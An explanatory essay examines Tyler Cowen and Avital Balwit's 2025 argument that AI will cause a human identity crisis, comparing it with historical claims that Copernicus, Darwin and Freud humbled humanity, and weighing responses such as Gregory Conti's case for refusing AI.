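# Cowen and Balwit on AI as the next blow to human self-image after Copernicus and Darwin

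## What Cowen and Balwit argued in May 2025

On 12 May 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* in The Free Press, an American online news and opinion outlet. In about 4,000 words, they argue that people will soon stop being the smartest beings they know of, that this will cause an identity crisis, and that people can get through it. The essay is part of a long debate about human specialness, the belief that humans hold a unique or highest place in the world.

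Two scientific changes dominate that debate. Before the sixteenth century, most educated Europeans believed that a motionless Earth stood at the centre of the universe. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus argued for heliocentrism, the view that the Earth moves around the Sun, which makes it one planet among others. In 1859 Charles Darwin argued for common descent, the view that humans share ancestors with animals and other living things. Many later writers count both as demotions, changes in knowledge or circumstance that lower the place people believed they held. In the standard version, given by Mao, Bianchi and colleagues, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Copernicus displaced people from the centre of the universe, Darwin displaced them from the pinnacle of biological life, Freud dealt a third blow, and AI is the fourth.

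Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University. Topol, in *Tyler Cowen*, credits him with 17 books, a podcast and a Free Press column, besides Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. Balwit had already written in a 2024 essay that the next five years might be her last years of work. She wrote that essay in a personal capacity, according to Buteau in *Lessons from Avital Balwit*, a digest of her writing. Cowen added a similar notice to the joint essay, saying that her views do not reflect those of her company, Anthropic. She is still not a disinterested witness, because Anthropic makes Claude, the AI model at the centre of her part of the essay.

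### The argument and the forecasts

Cowen and Balwit expect AI to cause an identity crisis, but they also expect people to survive it. People have always been the smartest beings they knew, and AI ends that. Those who have based their worth on intellect will be discouraged and lose their settled sense of worth once a machine outthinks them. The desires for status and company that intellect used to serve will remain, but people can satisfy them in other ways.

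Four days after the essay was published, Lee Rainie, who directs the Imagining the Digital Future Center, repeated three of its questions in a response, *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human* (Rainie, 2025): what being human will amount to once machines are far cleverer than people, what sets human minds apart, and what remains for the species to do. These need different kinds of answer. An economist can say a good deal about the third, since people may find paid work even where a machine could do it better. But that doesn't bear on whether human minds are special, and people with plenty of work can still feel outclassed.

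The step about losing heart also applies only to people who have staked their worth on intellect. Someone who draws self-respect from faith, children or a craft has no obvious reason to feel diminished by a machine that writes good memos. The size of the crisis therefore depends on how many people base their worth on thinking well, and how much they do so, which is an empirical question that progress in AI cannot settle.

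Cowen and Balwit base their forecasts on the claim that the cravings persist. They expect esteem to shift between kinds of work, lives to lengthen, and clubs and worship to grow. They also expect people to keep competing, but over looks or AI companions. Balwit's other essays suggest which work might hold its value. According to Buteau, Balwit expects customers to keep preferring humans for counselling and care because those roles rest on a relationship, but she presents this as a guess about preferences, not as proof that the jobs are safe. She also describes enjoying ballet without excelling at it, and an AI researcher who surfs and practises jiu-jitsu for the experience.

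Balwit gives her fullest advice in a 2025 companion essay, *Career Advice from the AI Frontier*, which Buteau also summarizes. To stay useful, she argues, workers should learn fast, let go of outdated expertise, and spend less time producing text and more time setting goals and judging results, as she does when she acts as editor-in-chief of emails that Claude drafts. She also advises people to cultivate kindness, courage, persistence and humour, so that their self-respect does not depend only on cognitive performance.

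Balwit's advice about staying useful is in tension with her own forecast. She warns readers not to assume that today's harder mental tasks offer permanent protection, and she treats the need for human oversight as something to revisit as models improve. On that view, the human editor's job is temporary. If she is right about where the models are heading, only her advice about self-respect will last, and ambitious young professionals will find that advice the hardest to follow.

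This reasoning does not depend on Copernicus or Darwin. Cowen's blog post introducing the essay mentions neither man, nor do the two introductions that The Free Press ran, nor does Rainie's response. The two earlier cases can supply a precedent, which matters most for the hopeful half of the argument. If people took two such blows and went on thinking well of themselves, they may absorb another. That inference is only as good as the history behind it. It also requires the cases to be alike, and they differ in at least one visible way. Copernicus changed what people knew about the Earth without taking over their jobs, whereas the personal passages in the essay are about a machine that does the author's own work.

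### Two witnesses

Balwit writes that she "was Claude pre-Claude". She had prided herself on writing well quickly, and could produce 2,000 words an hour of memos, strategy documents and talking points. She says that skill is now obsolete. In May 2025 she still thought she was a better writer than Claude, but she could not write nearly as fast, and she expected the quality of its writing to match and then surpass hers. Each time she uses Claude for a task at work, she feels impressed by the product and humbled by how easily it does what used to make her feel "uniquely valuable".

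Balwit's other example is her partner, whose brilliance she calls a huge reason they are together. When she has a tough question, she now sometimes wonders whether to ask him or the model, and sometimes she chooses the model. She finds this "eerie and uncomfortable".

Cowen writes about his own situation with less emotion than Balwit. He is 63, has tenure at a state university, and is not personally worried about his future. But he asks himself every day how he will stay relevant, and how he can avoid "riding off the slow decay of a system that cannot last".

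These passages are good evidence that the experience is real. Cowen and Balwit both earn their living and their reputations by thinking and writing, both use the models heavily, and both describe a specific loss or fear. People like them also encounter the change early, so their reactions may indicate what others will feel later. Balwit's account is also somewhat more credible because she admits to discomfort with her own employer's product, although saying that it humbles her hardly makes the product look bad.

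The passages cannot show how common the feeling is, how strong it is in people who write for a living without enjoying it, or whether it fades. Neither author had lost anything material. Balwit had her job and by her own estimate still wrote better than the model, and Cowen could not easily lose his job. Much of what they report is dread of the future, and people often misjudge how they will feel when it comes. In the story about the partner, Claude displaced the partner, but only Balwit gives an account. A second family anecdote, which Buteau takes from her career essay, suggests the opposite. Her mother found Claude's advice about retirement moving but still wanted to talk it over with her daughter.

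Cowen is also unusual in how he spends the time and energy that AI frees. He has reported using it to read Trollope and plan his next column, which is a poor guide to what the average user does. "Good for him!" MacLean replied in *Not Letting AI Master Us*. But MacLean worries that earlier technology had already weakened the discipline of memorising, taking notes and focusing patiently, and that AI now also spares people the labour of producing their own thoughts.

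### How the authors and their editor presented it

Cowen announced the essay on Marginal Revolution in a short post with a slightly different title, *How will AI change what it means to be human?* Most of the post is Balwit's passage about Claude and her partner, followed by Cowen's own about relevance. He added that it amazes him how few people ponder such questions, and he called one common reason for not doing so, "Oh, it hallucinates!", "the fool's trap of 2025". An AI model hallucinates when it fluently states falsehoods as though they were facts.

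The remark is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from today's errors that machines will never outthink people, because those errors come from one model at one date. Balwit makes a similar complaint about critics who judge AI only by the tasks it still fails, and she adds a useful test, which is to compare the system with the person who would otherwise do the job, not with the world's best expert. But the remark is unfair to a doctor or lawyer who worries about invented facts without making any forecast. They may just be deciding whether to rely on the system this week, and for that they need to know its error rate.

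Bari Weiss, the founder and editor of The Free Press, introduced the essay the next day as the most important the outlet had ever run on the AI revolution. Weiss (2025) wrote that AI will create "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced" and that the essay explains how everyone can survive it. A line above her text promised an age of unprecedented flourishing. Her claim is stronger than the claim that AI is another blow like those from Copernicus and Darwin, because it ranks this crisis above whatever crises followed them. Nobody can make that ranking without knowing how deep the earlier crises were.

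Weiss also interviewed Cowen and Balwit on 13 May in a 45-minute livestream for paying subscribers. The Free Press' *How to Prepare for the AI Takeover* lists the topics: whether people are helping to build tools that will make them obsolete, what the change will mean for human flourishing, and how to adapt in practice to machines "much, much smarter than us".

Rainie's response was more measured. His centre had put similar questions to scores of experts for a report, *Being Human in 2035*, and they were split over whether the change would be for the better or the worse. Cowen and Balwit expect both loss and gain, so this does not refute them, but it shows that informed people disagree about how the two will balance.

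### Cowen's later statements

Cowen has kept returning to the fear he expressed in May 2025 about his own relevance. In March 2026 he posted extracts from a review by Jônadas Techio of his book *The Marginal Revolution*. He called the review "interesting throughout" and presumed Techio had written it with the help of language models. Techio contrasts the human thinkers behind past breakthroughs, who needed university chairs or independence from the church, with a neural network that needs neither. The machine that replaces the economist, he writes, is not a better economist but "a different kind of thing entirely". Under the heading *Sentences to ponder* (2026), Cowen also reprinted Techio's suggestion that the book may prove only that Cowen "remains good at something the field no longer needs".

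Cowen gave his fullest answer on 8 July 2026, in a talk at Google DeepMind in London to an audience that included many philosophers. He spoke about life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. (Cowen doubts that the concept is well defined and prefers to speak of a continuum.) In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) expects that for a long time to come people will be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, rather than idle and empty as people often imagine.

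Cowen reasons that strong AI will force people to rebuild nearly every institution, from think tanks and film studios to governments, and that they may do it badly. As an example of bad rebuilding, he cites Buffalo, New York, where he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and those put up after the Second World War horrible. He also expects the work to be slow. The United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. Cowen expects AI to take less time than that, but he thinks the people he knows at Anthropic who give it a year or two are badly wrong.

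Meanwhile, the reward for effort rises. A person who learns to use AI now gains a lead over rivals, even among dog trainers, and an 18-year-old who waits until 23 to learn starts years behind. So people work harder in the short run, even if AI eventually brings more leisure. Cowen, then 64, predicted that he would never see that leisure unless AI greatly extended his life. He noted that working more now and less later looks odd to economists, who usually expect people to spread work and rest evenly over time.

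This emphasis differs markedly from the identity crisis Cowen and Balwit described in 2025, but the two are compatible. Urgent work gives people purpose but no reason to think human minds are special, and someone can be indispensable to rebuilding a city council and still feel stupid beside the software. In the talk, Cowen also expects many people to lose out. He expects the return on being an intellectual to fall because the models outperform people on knowledge. Established figures like him can "run out the clock", but fewer young people will manage to replace them. He is more pessimistic about those he calls people who follow the rules, the clever and diligent graduates who fill London's law, finance and consulting firms. He supposes that two-thirds of them are "toast" within 20 to 25 years, meaning that they will end up in duller, lower-paid jobs, not that they will starve.

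Cowen gives up the idea that everyone suffers. He guessed on stage that perhaps 85 percent of people outside a room of academics would think it sounds awesome if they were told that life will depend more on looks, talk and physical presence and less on books. If that is anywhere near right, the crisis mainly affects the educated minority whose standing rests on what they know, and Weiss's phrase about humanity is far too broad. Cowen partly concedes that his own view has this bias. He would like the world to go on valuing people like him, and he wonders aloud whether that is a sound judgement or a "greedy, selfish little intuition".

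In the talk, Cowen expands on several of the essay's forecasts. He expects looks and charisma to count for more, though in his experience charismatic people are often not especially handsome. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances and written fewer books, because he thinks people will compete on presence. He guesses that 2 percent of people will use AI to write their own sacred texts, mostly as additions to existing faiths, and that clergy will lose some authority once believers take their questions about scripture to a model. He expects gathering data for AI systems and taking part in experiments to become two large sources of work. He also expects audiences to keep caring that a human made a work, even though AI may be better at logic. A Taylor Swift love song, for example, means more because it came from a woman in love.

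Two months before the talk, Cowen wrote about *The God Test*, Robert Wright's book on AI. Fortune (2026) describes Wright as the founder of the interview site Bloggingheads.tv and the writer of the newsletter NonZero. The blog New Savanna reprinted Cowen's post in full as *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright’s The God Test* (2026). In Cowen's paraphrase, Wright holds that people ought to feel some awe at AI, that a good outcome depends on steering that awe well, and that neither those who want to speed AI up nor those who fear doom think on a cosmic enough scale. Cowen agrees with much of the book but says he cares more about small things, such as Rainier cherries.

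Cowen predicts that what people find awesome will change, perhaps not for the better, and that much of the arguing over it will really be about relative status. He calls this a Straussian reading, after the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who looked for hidden meanings beneath what writers openly said. The prediction extends the essay's claim that people will still crave status after losing their intellectual supremacy. The essay itself can be read the same way. A Straussian will ask whose worth a professor and a fast writer have in mind when they warn that humanity faces a crisis of worth. Such readings are very hard to prove wrong, since any denial can be taken as a further attempt to hide the real meaning. Cowen offers the prediction as something "interesting to follow" and names no observation that would count against it.

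The post ends with doubt about whether people are still good at developing grand visions that could succeed Christianity and the Enlightenment. New Savanna's author considered this the critical line. He thought that nobody currently has such a vision and that people need to get over the awe spectrum before they can find one.

By December 2026 Cowen was treating the models' superiority as settled. In *AI is about to expose you*, a Free Press column, Cowen (2026) writes that language models "know much, much more than we do". He compares having one to hand to having a magic genie, and argues that what people wish for reveals what they are like. He describes users who hand in unchecked output because they only ever wanted work that would pass, friends who run his statements through an AI to catch him in an error, and others who ask about the history of the street they are walking down. He says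 that what he learns about most of his friends this way is heartening. In his account, curiosity now sets people apart instead of knowledge, and he has already begun to rank his acquaintances by it.

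## The historical record of Copernicus, Darwin and the blows said to follow

### From Darwin's obituary to Freud

On 25 January 1883 the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave a speech to the Academy of Science, before ministry officials and the royal family, to mark the silver wedding of the Prussian crown prince and princess. He added a short obituary of Darwin, who had died the previous April, at the end. Finkelstein (2019), in *Haeckel and du Bois-Reymond*, quotes the obituary's central line: "Darwin seems to me to be the Copernicus of the organic world." Du Bois-Reymond meant that Copernicus had removed the Earth from the centre of the cosmos and Darwin had removed humans from the centre of nature.

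Other naturalists drew the same comparison. The anatomist Richard Owen made it somewhat grudgingly in a letter. According to History of Information, he added that Copernicus had not understood how the planets travel around the Sun and had left that to Galileo, Kepler and Newton. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel, whose popular books on evolution sold in the hundreds of thousands, held that Copernicus and Darwin had corrected the two great errors of Genesis: that humans live at the centre of the universe and that they stand apart from the lower animals. (The blog essay *Dust in an Infinite Sky* covers Haeckel's role.) Du Bois-Reymond and Haeckel both meant the comparison as praise for Darwin.

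Freud wanted to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis. His paper came out in a Hungarian literary magazine in January 1917, and in German later that year. In the English translation, *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, Freud (1920) begins by saying that the difficulty is emotional, not intellectual, and that something about the theory puts its hearers off. He supposed that an infant's whole capacity for love is at first directed at itself, and that some of it always remains there even after the child comes to love other people and things. He called this self-love narcissism and thought that scientific research had badly wounded it three times.

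Copernicus dealt the cosmological blow by displacing the Earth from the central position that people had taken as a sign that they were lords of the world. Darwin dealt the biological blow by showing that humans come from animals and still carry evidence of this in body and mind. Psychoanalysis dealt the psychological blow, which Freud considered the most painful. It taught that nobody can wholly tame the sexual impulses and that much of the mind works outside awareness, so the ego "is not master in its own house". Freud found it unsurprising that the ego refuses to believe this.

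That conclusion was very convenient for Freud. *The Fourth Humiliation* (2026), a blog post from Behrens Science Museum, notes that Freud ranked himself with Copernicus and Darwin while explaining away his detractors. People resist unwelcome errors as well as unwelcome truths, so their resistance is no evidence either way.

Later versions of Freud's argument tend to omit two details that matter for the comparison with AI. Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves around the Sun, but he dated the wound to human self-image to the time when the idea "achieved general recognition". On his account, a discovery does not wound people until it is widely accepted. He also thought that the gulf between humans and animals was a late invention. He wrote that children see no such gulf, and that peoples who trace their descent from a totem animal find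 nothing repugnant in it. If he was right, human specialness is a belief that only some cultures teach, and a blow to it will affect some cultures more than others.

When Freud repeated the list in his *Introductory Lectures on Psychoanalysis*, he changed the Copernican insult to the Earth being "only a tiny speck" in a system of barely conceivable size. That is a different complaint from the Earth being off-centre, and a person may mind one without minding the other.

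### Machines join the list

The MIT historian Bruce Mazlish added machines to the list in a 1967 essay, "The Fourth Discontinuity", and expanded it into a book in 1993. He took the term "discontinuity" from the psychologist Jerome Bruner and used it for a break that people imagine between themselves and the rest of the world. Mazlish argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each closed one such break, and that the one between people and machines remained. According to Publishers Weekly, he believed that people differ from machines only in degree.

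Mazlish claimed that humans and machines are akin, and he did not need clever machines to argue it. According to the Kirkus review of *The Fourth Discontinuity*, his material runs from the Jewish golem and a mechanical duck that delighted eighteenth-century Paris to Charles Babbage's calculating engine and Pavlov's research on behaviour. The reviewer accepted that people and machines had shaped each other, but thought that their sameness would probably remain a metaphor. A person could accept all of Mazlish's claim and still think humans much cleverer than machines.

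In his 2014 book *The Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi named the computing pioneer Alan Turing as the successor to Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, and argued that people had lost their monopoly on reasoning and handling information. In a 2024 essay, the theorist Benjamin Bratton sorted reactions to AI into the five stages of grief and described AI as a Copernican trauma in the making.

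In *The Third Humbling of Humanity*, Mounk, a political scientist, thinks Freud's discovery is not comparable to those of Copernicus and Darwin, and that later research has debunked it in the form Freud presented. He instead counts machines that outdo people at creative work as the third blow. One of his examples is an informal poll on X in which a translation from the *Odyssey* by OpenAI's GPT-4o received more than twice as many votes as the most popular human one.

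Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Hinton, call AI a fourth "decentering" and trace the idea to Freud's narcissistic wounds. They stress that people lose their position at the apex of intelligence this time, whether or not the machines are conscious.

| Author | Year | Earlier blows counted | What machines take away, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazlish | 1967, book 1993 | Copernicus, Darwin, Freud | The belief that people differ in kind from machines |
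| Floridi | 2014 | Copernicus, Darwin, Freud | A monopoly on reasoning and handling information |
| Bratton | 2024 | Copernicus, as the model for such shocks | The belief that intelligence is unique to humans |
| Mounk | about 2025 | Copernicus, Darwin | Superiority in creative work |
| Cowen and Balwit | 2025 | None in Cowen's post introducing the essay | The position of smartest beings that people know of |
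| Cambria and colleagues | 2026 | Copernicus, Darwin, Freud | The top place in intelligence |

Cowen and Balwit belong in the table because their claim resembles the others there, but there is no evidence that they took it from any of those. Rainie repeated their questions about minds and what is left for people to do, which a writer can arrive at by using Claude for a week.

Writers who rank the blows tend to put the one they propose last and call it the worst. Freud thought the psychological blow the most painful. Mounk expects that the creative one "could be the most severe" yet, and Cambria and colleagues call theirs uniquely disruptive. They may be right this time, but a writer will nearly always judge a recent blow to be worse than one that people got over before anyone now living was born.

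Some writers on AI also still attribute disagreement to wounded pride, as Freud did with his critics. Cambria and colleagues describe two common reactions to AI, treating it as a mere tool and imagining it as a rival super-agent, and diagnose both as defences of a narcissistic self-image. Mounk calls the usual arguments against machine intelligence a form of "cope", in the tradition of the priests who denied that humans descend from apes. Some people surely do argue from wounded pride. But others think a language model is a tool because they have looked at how it works, or fear a rival agent because they have read the research on how such systems misbehave, and speculating about their feelings does not rebut their reasons.

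### Was the centre of the universe an honour?

Dennis Danielson, an intellectual historian at the University of British Columbia, has spent years disputing an assumption behind all of these lists, that people before Copernicus were proud of living at the centre. In *The Great Copernican Cliché*, Danielson (2001) objects to the habit, common in school textbooks, of equating an Earth-centred universe with a human-centred one. He thinks this is unfair to medieval cosmology and hides how flattering the Copernican system was to humans. His first point, as *Was the Copernican model a demotion for human beings?* (2005) summarizes it, is that earlier thinkers believed the Earth was *at* the centre of the universe, which is not the same as being the centre.

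In Aristotle's physics, which dominated European teaching into the seventeenth century, earth was the heaviest element, and heavy things settled at the centre of the universe. Danielson, in *The Bones of Copernicus*, concludes that people were placed there because of weight, not nobility. Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, explains why the centre was also considered the lowest place. People had always thought of the sky as up and the ground as down. When astronomers made the heavens a sphere, the bottom had to be its centre, the only point as far as possible from every part of the surface. Because the centre was low, people easily came to think of it as base.

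Writers before and after Copernicus described the Earth as a lowly place. Dante put the pit of hell at its core. In 1486 the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico placed the Earth among "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world". After Copernicus's death, Montaigne wrote that people live in the lowest storey of the house, as far as possible from heaven. Even Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a prominent persecutor of Galileo, wrote in 1615 that the Earth "is very far from heaven", according to Physics Today's *The Copernican myths*.

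The early Copernicans therefore described the Earth's move as a promotion. Galileo wrote in 1610 that the Earth was no longer the sump where the universe's filth collects and had joined "the dance of the stars". Kepler liked the Earth's new position for practical reasons. Three planets lay outside its orbit, Mercury, Venus and the Sun lay inside, and its yearly motion carried astronomers around so that they could take their measurements. He thought no globe was nobler or more suitable for man.

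This evidence is good, but it comes from moralists, a poet and two astronomers who were promoting a theory. A preacher who called the Earth a dung heap may have wanted his listeners to think about heaven, and Galileo had good reason to make his system attractive. Pico's remark is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that a person's rank depends on their place in the cosmos, because it comes from a work that many people regard as a manifesto of humanism. Stoffel notes the same puzzle in medieval thought generally, which put humans in the lowest place but ranked them above the stars and only a little below the spirits on the scale of beings. Christian doctrine can explain much of that high rank, since it taught that God had made people in his image and had become one of them, and moving the Earth contradicted neither belief.

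Stoffel also thinks that Danielson's side has overcorrected. He argues that the old cosmos did flatter people, but through the Earth's rest, not its position. The heavens moved around a still Earth that received their benefits, and many defenders of the old system took this as confirmation that the cosmos existed for humans. Copernicus set the Earth in motion, though by Stoffel's account he went on believing that God had created the world for man. How early readers felt about heliocentrism would then depend on how they pictured the centre. Those who thought of it as the bottom of the cosmos saw a humble Earth promoted for no clear reason and the Sun moved to the lowest place, while those who had already come to think of it as a throne saw the Earth lose it. Stoffel describes this model as his own and says that historians have neglected the decades when both pictures were in use, so nobody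 can yet say how many readers reacted in each way.

Historians can date the story of the demotion. Danielson first finds it in France, more than a century after Copernicus died in 1543. Cyrano de Bergerac, in a comic novel of 1657 about a trip to the Moon, mocked the arrogance of people who think that nature exists to serve them. In 1686 Bernard de Fontenelle, a popularizer of science, praised Copernicus for knocking down human vanity. Singham (2007), writing in Physics Today, judges that the story had taken hold completely by the late eighteenth century. In 1810 Goethe wrote that no discovery had affected the human spirit more, because it made the Earth give up the "colossal privilege" of the centre. By then people had placed the Sun at the centre for so long that they saw the centre as a place of honour, and they assumed that people in the Middle Ages had seen it the same way.

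It is fair to reply that if later generations felt demoted, the feeling is all that matters for an identity crisis, even if it rested on a mistake about medieval cosmology. Stoffel accepts this and regards it as the true part of the myth. Freud's dating also allows for it. The best evidence comes from Nietzsche, who asked whether man's "will to self-belittlement" had not advanced irresistibly since Copernicus and pictured humans sliding from the centre towards nothingness. Pascal wrote in the seventeenth century that the silence of infinite space terrified him, although it was the size of the universe that frightened him.

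The reply supports the claim that people felt demoted, but somewhat weakens the historical precedent. Cyrano and Fontenelle did not report any pain of their own. They enjoyed seeing other people's vanity deflated, and Stoffel argues that this pleasure is why the story lasts, since modern readers who accept the humiliation get to feel brave and clever for having seen through an illusion. And if a sense of demotion arrived a century late, through popular books, those books were partly responsible for it.

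### What Darwin's opponents feared

Distress over Darwin is easy to document. Du Bois-Reymond's obituary speech for Darwin set off a furore in 1883. One conservative newspaper called the speech treasonous, another accused him of equating man with an ape, and a third complained of a "bestial doctrine". Critics sent him his own photograph with "Look at this ape!" written on the back. The Prussian parliament then argued angrily about him for two days.

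In Finkelstein's account of the quarrel, du Bois-Reymond's opponents were defending many different things. Ludwig Windthorst, who led the Catholic Centre Party, said that evolution was incomplete and unproven, that it denied the biblical account of creation on which the Church's teaching rested, and that teaching it without reproof broke a constitution founded on Christian doctrine. Adolf Stöcker, the leader of an antisemitic Protestant party, was appalled that a professor had preached materialism at a public ceremony, and foresaw the ruin of German culture. Several critics objected to du Bois-Reymond's habit of calling women "human mother-animals". An aristocrat begged him to drop the phrase, saying that abusing women had never been the German way. Hurt pride about apes was part of the quarrel, but so were the authority of scripture, public morals, good manners and the question of who should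 hold a state chair.

A similar case, and the best-known English one, is the 1860 Oxford debate between the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley and Bishop Samuel Wilberforce. In Cambria and colleagues' retelling, Wilberforce attacked Darwin's theory on theological and moral grounds and ridiculed what it implied about human dignity. They concede that contemporary accounts differ on what the two men said and who won.

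Darwin's supporters had a different worry, which was the loss of purpose in nature. Du Bois-Reymond thought shared ancestry was an old idea, since Goethe, Lamarck and others had long ago noticed how alike living bodies are. The new idea for him was natural selection, which replaced purpose with blind necessity. He welcomed it, but still compared anyone who held on to the theory to a man clinging to a plank that barely keeps him afloat. His distress had little to do with humanity's rank, since a universe without purpose would be just as bleak for a species at the top of it.

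Belief in human superiority survived Darwin fairly well. Freud wrote that Darwin had put an end to the presumption that man was better than the animals, but plenty of Darwin's readers kept the presumption and changed the grounds for it. They could now rank humans highest for having advanced furthest, rather than because God had made them so. In Finkelstein's description, Haeckel arranged nature like an old aristocracy, with family trees, tables of ranks and signs of nobility. German workers eagerly bought Haeckel's books, as they welcomed any doctrine that made progress a law of nature. Du Bois-Reymond doubted that evolution meant advance and ridiculed Haeckel's pedigrees as fiction, but his lectures, which reached about 25,000 students over three decades, did not end the belief in an evolutionary ladder. That belief also had an ugly side, since Haeckel ranked human races on the same ladder.

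Humanity's growing power also made it easier to accept ideas such as descent from apes. Mounk points out that during the centuries of humbling, the human population grew from under 500 million in 1500 to more than eight billion, and people came to dominate most of the habitable land.

### What two contested precedents can support

Copernicus's case doesn't show how long people take to recover from such a blow. Those who first heard his theory left little sign of feeling lowered by it, and the sense of demotion grew as acceptance did. Darwin's case shows more clearly that adjustment can be slow. Members of the Prussian parliament were still shouting about him 24 years after *On the Origin of Species*, a Tennessee court convicted a schoolteacher for teaching human evolution in 1925, and many religious believers reject it today. Much of the adjustment probably came from children who grew up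 with the idea rather than adults who made peace with it, which is little help to an adult in Balwit's position. Cambria and colleagues cite these earlier shifts as grounds for expecting societies to absorb this one, though they also say that the earlier ones took long study to sink in, whereas people meet AI every day at work.

The record is more useful for showing who gets hurt. In 1883 the loudest protests came from pastors, Catholic politicians and conservative editors, whose authority or politics depended on the doctrine of creation, while workers and many naturalists were pleased. This evidence comes from newspapers and parliaments, which overrepresent people with a platform. Still, the pattern fits Cowen's later guess that AI will mostly trouble people whose standing rests on knowledge.

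Mounk reasons that people came to terms with learning that they were not at the centre of the universe and that they descended from animals, so "surely" they can somehow come to terms with AI. Two cases would be weak evidence even if both were sound, and in one of them the first generation may have had nothing to recover from. In neither case did the new knowledge compete with anyone for work or esteem. The cases do support a more modest expectation, that people who lose one reason for thinking highly of themselves are good at finding another. Cowen and Balwit's forecast that esteem will move to other qualities is of this kind.

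In the hopeful version of the Copernican story, as Stoffel reconstructs it, people gave up a dignity based on their position in space and gained a better one based on their intelligence, which had worked out the truth against the evidence of the senses. But Cowen and Balwit now expect machines to surpass human intelligence. Anyone who recovers this time will have to rely on something else, perhaps the kindness and courage that Balwit recommends, which neither Copernicus nor Darwin tested.

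## Does being outthought lower human standing?

Writers who place AI in a line with Copernicus and Darwin seldom spell out how an event in astronomy, biology or engineering could lower anyone's standing. The reasoning they need has the same shape in all three cases:

1. Human standing rests on a feature that people have, or in which they lead.
2. An event shows that people lack the feature, or ends their lead in it.
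3. So human standing falls.

| Case | The feature | The event | Did people have the feature before? | Could people have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | A position at the centre of the universe | He argues that the Earth moves around the Sun | No | No, they could only have suppressed the news |
| Darwin | An origin separate from the animals | He argues that humans and animals share ancestors | No | No, for the same reason |
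| AI | The highest intelligence that people know of | Companies build machines that outthink people | Yes | Yes, at least in principle |

The argument has a gap in every row, because someone who loses one ground for their standing may have others. The conclusion follows only if the lost feature was the sole ground, or so much of it that nothing else could make up the difference. The Copernican row fails this test for the many medieval thinkers who put humans in the lowest place in the cosmos and still ranked them above the stars.

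"Standing" can mean moral worth, which governs how others ought to treat a person, or rank on some measure, or self-esteem. A machine that outthinks everyone lowers people's rank in thinking ability by definition, but it doesn't obviously change their moral worth, since few people believe that a clever person may mistreat a slow one. The identity crisis that Cowen and Balwit predict is mainly about self-esteem, which can fall even for bad reasons.

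### Discovery and invention

Copernicus and Darwin described what had always been true. If living away from the centre of the universe lowers human standing, then that standing was as low in Dante's time, before Copernicus, as in Galileo's, after him. Copernicus changed only what people believed about it. AI is different because people really were the smartest beings they knew of, and they are losing that position because AI developers are building a rival.

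The AI case is stronger than those of Copernicus and Darwin in one respect, because people lose something they actually had. It is weaker in another, because being the smartest is a comparison, and a person can lose a comparison without changing, as the tallest man in a village does when someone taller moves in. Darwin's readers learned something about what they were, while a lawyer whom a machine outperforms learns about the machine, and her mind works as well as it did before.

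AI does contain an element of discovery, though. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe how AI separates the products of thought from the thinking that used to produce them. A human mathematician would work through special cases and generalize, but a model can supply a valid proof without doing so. This was presumably as possible in principle in Copernicus's time as it is now, but people only found out by building the machines. Klowden and Tao's phrase "cognitive analogue of the Copernican revolution" fits this part of the case well. If every AI company closed tomorrow, people would regain their lead, but they would still know that a machine can write a decent essay.

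### Adapt or refuse

People can turn down an invention, unlike a discovery. In July 2026, Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton, argued in the American online magazine Compact for turning down AI. He accepts the comparison with Copernicus and Darwin more fully than Cowen and Balwit do. He writes that generative AI has "done nothing less than change the place of human beings in ...", because humans are no longer the only beings with language. Both classical and Christian philosophers had treated humans' relationship to the word as what set them apart from other species.

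Conti concludes that people should resist by limiting the spread of AI that imitates human personality and competes with human authors and artists, and by ending the pursuit of superintelligence. He doesn't find it reassuring that people adapted to railways and factories. Those inventions made particular material processes more efficient, often doing more human harm than people now remember, whereas AI companies are trying to surpass people in thought and creation generally. To show that a society can refuse a technology, he cites human cloning, which law and custom severely restrict. He also points out that rich countries forgo the output they could get from child labour.

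Conti argues that advice to adapt misdescribes the choice people face, because powerful technologies are rarely optional for long. Within about a decade, smartphones went from being used by a minority of American phone users to being a practical requirement for many jobs and schools, though no law required anyone to own one. He expects the same of AI, so that either everyone will in effect have to use it or nobody will. Someone who follows Balwit's career advice may do well, but had no say in whether that advice should be necessary.

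Cowen doubts that refusing AI can work. In his London talk, he expected political movements to try to slow or stop it, and protectionism to have some effect. But he could not see how anyone would keep the more productive technology out of the market in the long run, since people can do AI work from other countries. Klowden and Tao also think it is too late to return to a world without AI. They add that strict regulation now would mostly shut down the better uses, such as scientific research, and leave the wasteful and malicious ones.

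Cloning is a weak precedent for a ban on AI. Few people want to clone themselves, and a country that forbids it gives up very little to its rivals, while nearly every business has some use for AI and every government worries about falling behind. Child labour is a better example because employers did profit from it, but a country could ban it without every other country following. Still, Cowen doubts only that a ban would hold, and the difficulty of stopping AI is no reason to think the result will be good. If Conti is right about the harm, a ban that held for twenty years might be well worth having.

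They disagree more deeply about what would be left for people to value. In a second Compact essay that summer, Conti argued that esteem cannot simply move to other activities, because people need vocations and not only hobbies. He borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's idea that some states of mind come only as by-products of aiming at something else. A surgeon finds purpose in her work because she believes she is healing the sick. If she operated in order to feel purposeful, and didn't care whether the patients recovered, the feeling would not come. Conti infers that once anyone can get the same or a better result by pressing a key, nobody will be able to keep believing that their work matters, and only play will remain.

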